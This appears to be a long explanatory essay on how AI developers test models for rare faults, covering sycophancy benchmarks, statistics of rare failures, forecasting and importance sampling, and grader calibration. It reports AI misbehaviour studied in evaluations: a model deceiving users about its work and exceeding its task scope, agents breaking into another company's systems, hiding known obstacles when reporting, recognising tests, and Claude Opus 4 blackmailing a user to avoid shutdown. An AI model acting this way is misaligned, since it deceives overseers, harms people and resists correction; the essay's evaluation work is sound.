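- whether it plays along with delusional statements.

Models differ substantially on each part, but scores on the four parts are only weakly related, so a model that does well on one may do badly on another. The benchmark's makers suggest that each part may capture a fairly independent aspect of sycophancy, or that some parts may not measure it very well.

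In April, GPT-4o could have done well on a test of whether a model changes its position to match the user's, even while it was telling people they were prophets. Of Syco-bench's four tests, the one for delusions would probably have been the most useful to OpenAI. None of the four directly measures whether a model fuels a user's anger or urges impulsive actions, two of the faults on OpenAI's list. Syco-bench also runs its tests both with and without the system prompt that a provider uses on its website. This is a sensible precaution, because OpenAI's emergency repair on Sunday night was a change to the system prompt.

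Hullman doubts that the list of tests could ever be complete. Any new reward signal can have side effects, so a developer has to re-examine the whole model after every change, including for faults it has never seen. She compares this to whack-a-mole. Tests for known faults are still worth adding, because those faults may come back. For unknown faults, developers depend on someone noticing something odd.

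### What a vague warning is worth

Hullman thinks experts who use a model may be better than benchmarks or crowd votes at detecting subtle shifts. But she doubts their judgements are stable, or that they reveal much about how risky an update is. She expects people's sense of what is appropriate to change as they learn what the models can do, and to differ somewhat from person to person. A tester who has used one version daily for months may also find any change of tone unpleasant at first. If testers felt vaguely uneasy before most updates, including harmless ones, OpenAI had some reason to discount their unease.

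How much a warning should count depends on how often testers give one when nothing is wrong. In the following example all the numbers are invented. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault, and testers flag 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, 100 are faulty and testers flag 60 of them. The other 900 are sound, and testers flag 135 of those. The chance that a flagged update is faulty is then

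$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.15 \times 0.9} = \frac{60}{195} \approx 31\%$$

Flagged updates are three times as likely to be faulty as updates overall, but more than two thirds of them are still sound. About 5% of unflagged updates are faulty. A developer that held back every flagged update would delay 135 sound ones to stop 60 faulty ones. This is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than 2.25 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. That condition seems easy to meet for a product with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had at the time.

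If testers instead flag half of all sound updates, the 60 correct warnings come with 450 false ones, and a flag raises the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 12%. OpenAI has not reported how its testers felt before the other major updates to GPT-4o, and the April warning became public only because the launch went wrong. One success chosen after the fact can't establish how reliable the testers are. A developer could find out by recording testers' verdicts before every launch and comparing them with what happened, though this would take many launches.

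Suppose the flagged update also passes a test suite that doesn't measure the fault. Faulty and sound updates pass it equally often, say 90% of the time. So 54 of the 60 faulty updates and about 121 of the 135 sound ones pass, and the chance of a fault is still 31%. No number of good results in mathematics and coding should have reassured OpenAI about sycophancy.

A suite that does measure the fault is much more informative. If 20% of faulty updates pass it and 95% of sound ones do, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 31% to about 9%, and a failure raises it to about 88%. This assumes that the suite doesn't tend to miss the same faults as the testers. So a developer who gets a vague warning can do better than obey or ignore it by finding out what the testers disliked and building a test for it. OpenAI could have asked them for the conversations that felt off and written a few hundred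 similar prompts, which might have identified the problem.

### When approval counts against an update

The A/B test measured users' approval, which may be higher for a more sycophantic model. *Are you the asshole?*, a press report on research into sycophancy, describes follow-up studies in which people talked with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted that model more. In related tests, researchers gave models more than 6,000 statements describing potentially harmful actions, and the models endorsed 47% of them on average. The rate ranged from 20% for a Qwen model to about 70% for DeepSeek, so the higher rates are evidently avoidable.

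To continue the invented example, suppose the fault is sycophancy, and that sycophantic updates win their A/B tests 80% of the time while sound updates win 60% of the time. Among the flagged updates, 48 faulty ones and 81 sound ones win. A win therefore raises the chance of a fault from 31% to about 37%, so a developer that takes it as reassurance is mistaken. Many other faults, such as broken code or slow answers, annoy users, and a win makes those less likely. The developer has to consider whether users would like the fault in question.

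OpenAI had another reason to be careful with its A/B result. It had added thumbs-up votes to the training reward and then used thumbs-up votes, among other signals, to judge the finished model. This training should make a good result more likely whether or not the answers improve in other respects. The training and test votes came from different occasions and perhaps different people, but any general liking for flattery would have affected both.

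Hullman adds that the company needs a model pleasant enough to bring people back. OpenAI's first statement partly addressed this with a plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. That should help with users who tire of flattery, but not with those who don't, and they may be the ones it harms most. The reforms listed in the longer account don't include a commitment to stop using votes as a reward.

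### Which promises OpenAI kept

The main promise on that list was to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI said it would do so on the basis of imperfect measurements or qualitative signals, even when the A/B test looked good. It also undertook to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and improve its test suites and A/B tests;
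- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Evidence from late 2026 is clearest for the last of these. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a public list of its safety documents, includes addenda for incremental updates, such as those to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the GPT-4o update, and its release notes included too little detail about it.

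OpenAI has also widened its testing of behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model OpenAI released that September, has sections on deceiving users about coding work and on what the model does when its search tool is broken. It also covers mental-health conversations with simulated users, hallucination tests based on cases that real users had flagged, and forecasts of misbehaviour from deployment simulation. But no heading in its chapters on safety, health, hallucination or alignment mentions sycophancy, the fault that started the reforms. OpenAI may test for it under another name or keep the results private.

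OpenAI had also promised a choice of default personalities in its first statement. It delivered this, but the reward for the "Nerdy" option led to the goblin mentions. This suggests that unexpected personality changes could still get past OpenAI's reviewers after the reforms.

It is harder to tell from outside whether OpenAI kept its promises about spot checks and volunteers. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. That is a staged release, not an opt-in trial to help the company decide whether to launch. Only OpenAI knows how much weight it now gives its testers' impressions when the metrics look good.

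### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI did hold back a model over its behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan after internal tests. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reports, citing the *New York Times*, that the model fell short of OpenAI's safety standards.

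The model had, however, improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, since a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should stop and ask. OpenAI gave more weight to the concern about behaviour than to the favourable result, reversing its choice in 2025. The next Astra model came out nearly two months later.

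The evidence was also much better than in 2025, because OpenAI's staff had seen specific behaviours in tests and the company could already measure some of them. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Neither Rai nor Mint identifies the tests that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, but a developer with such figures for earlier models can see when a successor is worse. The decision therefore supports OpenAI's claim that behaviour can block a launch, but it doesn't show that testers could block one on a feeling alone, as they would have had to do in 2025.

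OpenAI's 0% result was for one kind of task, and another test can give a different result. Mint also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company says it held back the earlier model partly because of "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done." The new model has a related problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Without comparable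 figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much of the fault OpenAI had fixed before launch.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning it more often recognised that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign of decline. This would follow if a model behaves better when it recognises a test than it does with real users, but the scores alone can't establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra does.

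## What can a limited number of trials show about how often a model fails?

In OpenAI's test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its intended scope. This result is stronger evidence the more tasks OpenAI ran, because a model that misbehaves once in a thousand attempts will usually get through a hundred without misbehaving. A tester who reads fifty replies and sees nothing wrong can't rule out rare failures either.

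### The chance of seeing a fault at all

Suppose a fault appears in a share $p$ of replies and a tester reads $n$ of them. Suppose also that the replies are independent random draws from real use, and that she recognises the fault whenever it appears. One reply is free of the fault with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ are free of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Her chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

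$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Few users would ever notice a fault that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, but a service that gives a billion replies a day would produce it 350,000 times daily. The table compares this fault with a more common one and a rarer one.

| Replies read | Fault in 1 of 100 | Fault in 35 of 100,000 | Fault in 3 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one tester) | 39% | 1.7% | 0.15% |
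| 3,000 (a hundred testers, 30 each) | almost 100% | 65% | 9% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

Even a hundred testers together would have about a one in three chance of missing the middle fault. For the rarest fault, a developer needs about 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The formula also works backwards, from a clean result to the rates it rules out. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

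$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 50 clean replies, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 6%. After 3,000, the bound is 0.1%, or 100 in 100,000, which is still nearly three times the rate of the middle fault. (The 95% describes the method: if the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.)

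Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They cite an earlier study that found no misreporting in 2,800 runs of a model trained against scheming. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930. They also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Typically, neither the original model nor the tuned one failed in 2,000 attempts, so the results didn't show whether the tuning had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to find out by counting failures alone.

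Measuring a fault's rate takes many more replies than detecting the fault. A count of $k$ failures has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so estimating the rate to within 20%, or two standard errors, takes about 100 failures. For the fault that appears in 35 of 100,000 replies, a developer would have to read about 286,000 replies to find that many.

### Obvious faults and unnoticed ones

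Some training accidents affect nearly every reply. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes one from a project that trained models to continue book passages in a happy tone. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the human labellers disliked. The text stayed fluent, instead of turning into gibberish as it normally would have, because the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

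Anyone who read a reply or two would have found this fault, but the researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed it only when training had finished. More samples wouldn't have helped, because nobody who could stop the training looked at one in time. The researchers suggest something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line, so that any labeller could halt a run that had gone wrong.

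Another very common fault in the same project was copying, which the labellers did not treat as a fault. After training on 60,000 human labels, the summarising models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time with Reddit posts and 98% of the time with news articles. Labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying, and they preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues admit that they failed to detect and penalise the copying during training.

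If readers recognise only a share $s$ of failures, the chance of finding one becomes $1-(1-sp)^n$. Suppose the fault occurs in 35 of 100,000 replies, and the hundred testers would notice it one time in five. Their chance of finding it falls from 65% to 19%, and finding no failures now bounds the rate at 0.5% instead of 0.1%. If nobody looks up the references, $s$ is zero for invented papers, and reading more replies won't reveal them.

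A model grader can read 100,000 replies, but when faults are rare, its false alarms distort the estimate more than its misses do. A grader that wrongly flags one sound reply in a thousand will flag about 100 sound replies along with the 35 faulty ones, so the developer will overestimate the failure rate almost fourfold. The developer can check the flagged replies by hand, or measure the grader's error rates on labelled examples and correct the estimate for them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect AI judge to certify that a failure rate is below some tolerance.

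### Unusual prompts and repeated trials

The failure rate $p$ depends on the prompts as well as the model. Suppose a model praises 35% of the hopeless business plans it is shown, and one prompt in a thousand contains such a plan. The fault then appears in 35 of 100,000 replies, but testers who ask only for recipes and code will never see it, however many replies they read.

Small differences in wording can also change how often a model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and used Grok-3 to generate 25 rewordings of each that weren't designed to trick a model. They then estimated how likely several open models were to comply. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful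 answer. For the riskiest rewording, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the chance was 19%. This is the worst case for one request, not a typical shift, but a test with only the original wording would have missed it.

The trials are often not independent either. If a model praises a bad plan once, it will probably keep praising it for the rest of the conversation. In the extreme case, either all 30 replies in a conversation contain the fault or none do, so the hundred testers have only a hundred independent trials, and their chance of finding the fault drops from 65% to 3.4%. Real conversations will fall between this extreme and full independence, so many short conversations are better than a few long ones for finding the fault.

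Running each prompt once can also miss harmful answers and hide differences between models. Angell and colleagues first ran 313 StrongREJECT requests once each on five open models, always selecting the most probable next word. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. The researchers then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, a difference of about ten percentage points.

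A grader judged all these answers. With 10,000 tries per request, a false-alarm rate of only 1 in 10,000 would by itself flag about 63% of the requests at least once. But under the same grader, another model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9%, so false alarms can explain only a minor part of Llama's 74% unless the grader errs much more often on Llama's answers.

### What a search can and can't prove

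An adaptive tester chooses her prompts instead of sampling replies at random. If she suspects that the model flatters people with bad business plans, she can describe one and ask for an opinion. If she's right, this raises the chance of a failure from 0.035% to 35% per reply. Seven separate attempts then give her a 95% chance of seeing the fault, whereas someone reading random replies would need about 8,600 for the same chance. If she's wrong, she gains nothing by choosing these prompts. Her suspicion may have come from an oddly warm reply to an ordinary question, which a scoring rule would have counted as a pass.

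If a model flatters a tester in three of seven attempts, she has shown that the fault exists, but she can't treat 43% as its overall rate because she chose prompts on which she expected the model to fail. The same applies to a red team's attack success rate.

Software that searches for bad prompts has similar limits. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that it may find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, or miss common ones because it searches among the wrong kind of prompt. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied very small models and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest events, methods that searched for a triggering input often found none and so estimated the probability as zero. The Alignment Research Center's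 *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs for any search to rule out catastrophic behaviour, and calls for ways to estimate its probability without finding an example.

### Error bars on test-suite scores

A test suite does produce a rate, but another set of questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a large imaginary pool. For pass-or-fail questions with an observed rate $\hat p$, the standard error is

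$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. In the first section's invented suite, the new chatbot made up papers in 60 of 400 answers, or 15%. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the interval runs from 11.5% to 18.5%.

This assumes that the 400 questions are independent. Suppose they cover only 40 subjects, each worded ten ways, and that for each subject the model invents papers under all ten wordings or none. The suite then contains only 40 independent observations, and the interval widens to between 4% and 26%. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores within a group. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from the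 simple formula. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

Comparing two versions on the same questions makes the result more precise. Suppose the old version fails 12 of the 400 questions and the new one fails 20, so the failure rate rises from 3% to 5%. If the developer treats the scores as coming from separate samples, the interval for the change runs from −0.7 to +4.7 points, which includes zero. Now suppose that 11 questions failed under both versions, one only under the old and nine only under the new. If the developer compares the versions question by question, the 390 questions with the same result under both add no noise. The interval is then +0.5 to +3.5 points, and the new version is evidently worse.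 This calculation requires the developer to keep the results for each question, not just the two averages.

Comparisons without error bars can mislead. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating error bars, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test suite needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

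A suite of that size is still far too small to measure rare faults. Kim, Gu and colleagues observe in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that models with near-perfect scores can differ greatly in reliability. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails a hundred times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time. On 1,000 questions, the worse model gets a perfect score 37% of the time and the better one 99% of the time, so a perfect score hardly distinguishes them.

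### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, get more out of a small sample by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. Two prompts may both have produced harmless answers, although the chance of a harmful one was one in a billion for the first and one in fifty for the second. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. If prompt $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure across $n$ prompts is

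$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

which is the earlier formula with a separate $p$ for each prompt. Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a small test set probably won't contain the worst prompts that users will send. So the researchers forecast how high the probabilities will go as the number of prompts grows.

They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test set. On this scale, extreme-value theory (the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, such as record floods) suggests that the highest scores should lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are:

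$$\log \frac{1}{n} \approx a\psi + b$$

Here $\psi$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten scores and extend the line to larger $n$. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. This tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line each further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third of its current value. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, although the model may never have failed in the test.

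Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote 100,000 requests per substance. In most of the experiments, a failure meant producing one particular harmful sentence, because the researchers could compute its probability directly instead of sampling thousands of answers. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

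The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Predictions of the chance of at least one failure across all requests, based on 1,000 test requests, were somewhat better, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. That chance could be high even when no single request was likely to cause a failure.

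In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a substance-specific keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. But all their tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, and none covered a deployment more than a thousand times larger than the evaluation. Because the line is fitted to only ten scores, it also depends a good deal on which prompts happen to be in the test set.

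### How the forecasts did on real prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

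They also worked out where the forecast's errors come from. Random noise in the test set tends to push the forecast up, which is the safer direction. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, describes over-prediction as the typical case. But the forecast comes out too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, or if real use includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test with a million prompts will probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred. Extrapolating from the test can't reveal them if they have nothing in common with the tested prompts.

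Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. They warn that a model trained this way may improve its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, and they recommend checks that were not used in training. When they sampled 8,064 longer replies from one trained model, none leaked the password, compared with 388 before training.

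### Making rare failures common

Other researchers deliberately make the model worse and then correct for it. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample $k$ answers from this altered model and give each harmful one a weight, the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one:

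$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an answer and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is on average 1/2,000 as likely as the altered model to write them. The estimate is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would most likely have included no harmful ones. This technique is called importance sampling. Unlike counting a red-teamer's successes, it is a legitimate way to estimate the failure rate, because the weights correct for the bias in how the answers were chosen.

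On the researchers' benchmarks, the method needed only 500 to 1,000 samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. For sycophancy and hallucination, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy because sycophancy was rarer. But the researchers used only 20 leading questions for each fault, so the results show how often the faults occur on those questions, not how often users encounter them. The researchers also needed access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

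Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a tuned model fails by first making failures common. They compare the probabilities that the original and tuned models assign to each next word, then reverse the change and continue past the original model until failures are frequent. In the secret-code example, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed at the setting they chose. They use the probabilities of those failing answers to estimate how quickly failures become rarer as the setting moves back, then extrapolate to the tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled attempts.

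This kind of extrapolation can miss failures that take several forms. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a closely related method, describes a model that insults people. As testers make the model worse, it may say "numbskull" more often but "buffoon" no more than before. Extrapolating from "numbskull" alone would underestimate how often the original model insults anyone. Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar weakness in importance sampling on longer pieces of code, where the altered model did not always reproduce every form of the failure.

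Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their method uses the model's internal activity to identify half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure, and periodically shifts effort towards them. Like the methods that alter the model, it needs a definition of failure. OpenAI could have supplied one for goblin mentions by listing the words, but for sycophancy it would first have had to decide which answers to count.

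## What do fixed test suites catch and miss?

To count sycophantic answers or invented references, a developer first has to decide exactly what counts as one, and every test suite depends on a decision like this. A claim that one model is safer than another is therefore only as good as the tests behind it. Anthropic explains in its guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

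### From one bad answer to a score

Many suites begin with a failure someone has already seen. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, staff who identify a new kind of failure often build a fixed set of tasks for it and track the results across later models. For example, the developer of the chatbot in the first section might do this after a tester finds that it invents references.

"No invented references" is too vague to score. The chatbot might cite a real paper with the wrong year, or one that doesn't support the claim. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for outside researchers, recommends splitting a complicated behaviour into separate pass-or-fail questions. The developer could ask whether each paper exists, whether its details are right, and whether it supports the claim.

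Anthropic also wants suites to distinguish more severe cases from less severe ones, but *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of the benchmarks it reviewed reduce safety to a pass or a fail. Under pass/fail scoring, a made-up paper on parish drainage counts as much as a made-up paper on the safe dose of a drug. The score would improve if an update removed ten made-up papers on drainage and added five on doses.

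The developer then needs prompts. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct prompts for tests with a single question and answer, and at least 100 for complex conversations. Experts rarely have time to write that many. For its tests on elections, Anthropic gave a language model a handful of questions from an expert probing exercise, and the model wrote hundreds more in the same format. This quickly turns manual probing into a test suite, though the new questions probably miss the same problems as the old ones.

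Some prompts should be about subjects with plenty of literature, so that the suite also catches overrefusal, where the model refuses or hedges when it should help.

As in the first section, a short program checks whether the papers exist and a model grader judges whether they support the claims. People grade a sample of the same answers to check the grader. The developer can then run the suite on each new version and compare the scores.

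In practice, these steps overlap. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied developers grading model outputs and setting up automatic graders. They observed that people need criteria to grade answers but revise those criteria as they grade, which they call criteria drift. For example, the chatbot's developer may not think about papers whose titles changed between draft and publication until one turns up.

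Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, however, that Anthropic advises developers to define what they want to measure before they test. A developer can still revise the criteria on a trial batch, then freeze them before the test. If the criteria change again later, the developer has to regrade the old version's answers, or a stricter rule will make the new version look worse by comparison. Anthropic also recommends involving subject-matter experts from the start. A librarian, for example, would have known about the changed titles.

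### How far to trust the grader

Model graders make systematic mistakes. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that they may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers, or prefer models from their own developer. A grader may also rate an answer with harmful instructions as safe because it includes a warning.

Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured LLM graders' preference for longer answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. Developers have since replaced these models, but the difference between them shows why each new grader needs its own check.

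Graders' preference for their own answers can also affect results, as it did in Itzhak and colleagues' simulated vibe tests. Anthropic's guidance lists a model that "grades itself or its relatives" among the common faults of evaluations. Yet Anthropic says that its models grade Claude's answers in its own pre-release safety tests, alongside human review. Human review is more important if the grader and the tested model share a weakness.

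Comparing a grader with people takes some care, because raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose experts read 200 of the chatbot's answers and find an invented paper in 30. A grader that passed every answer would agree with them 85% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the grader and the experts each flag an answer. The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of zero. Suppose a better grader flags 30 answers, the same number as the experts, and 20 of those flags are correct. It agrees with the experts on 180 of the 200 answers, or 90%. The agreement expected by chance is $0.15^2 + 0.85^2$, or 74.5%, so kappa is about 0.61.

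The developer can use the same labels to correct the suite's result. This grader catches a share $s$ = 20/30 of the faulty answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ = 10/170 of the sound ones. If it flags a share $q$ of all answers in the full suite, the estimated share of faulty answers is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If the grader flags 12%, the estimate is about 10%. This assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. If an update makes the chatbot's inventions more plausible, the experts have to label a new sample.

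Some judgements are still hard for models. Business Standard reports that in August 2026 Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The tested model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Checking a reference is much easier than judging a research proposal, so a grader for the chatbot's suite should do better.

### Changes too small to notice in conversation

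A fixed suite can reveal small differences that a tester would miss. Anthropic ran one suite on several Claude models to see how they respond to people who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. When the risk was clear, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and Opus 4.5 98.6% of the time. The newer model therefore gave half as many inappropriate responses, 14 in 1,000 instead of 28. A tester who read fifty responses from each would expect one or two inappropriate ones from the older model and about one from the newer, a difference too small to tell the models apart.

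The suite also included harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. Opus 4.1 refused none of them, and Opus 4.5 refused 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. The improvement on risky requests evidently didn't come from refusing everything on the subject.

Running the same suite in different settings can reveal changes that depend on the setting. Anthropic tested how often Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view when discussing politics. Through the API, which programmers use, the rate fell from 45.7% with Sonnet 5 to 41.4% with Sonnet 5.5. On the consumer website, claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, it rose from 52.9% to 60.2%. Anthropic advises researchers who are concerned about a consumer chatbot not to test through the API.

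Other people can also repeat a published test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined how AI companies assess whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. Benchmarks with closed questions and automatic grading made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch considers these the only evaluations that outsiders can easily compare over time and between companies. They can usually also read some example questions, which helps them interpret the score.

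If the chatbot's developer runs 1,000 prompts five times on each of two versions, the suite produces 10,000 answers. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person more than eight working weeks. A model grader can score them all, so people can read just a sample and the flagged answers.

### Faults outside the list

A test suite can only measure faults that its makers have listed, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o. A good score on a listed fault also doesn't rule out similar faults. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but its researchers again found concerning behavior when they tested models in a broader range of simulated settings.

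One explanation is that training taught the models to avoid blackmail but not other harmful actions. Another is that the new settings are more difficult. The score on the old tests would be high in either case, so it doesn't help determine which explanation is right.

OpenAI uses AI agents to explore how a model might misbehave and to find gaps in its test suite. The agents have found models using other people's credentials to complete a task, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a fixed test for it. The suite then covers that fault for future models, but it couldn't have detected the first case.

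### When test questions leak

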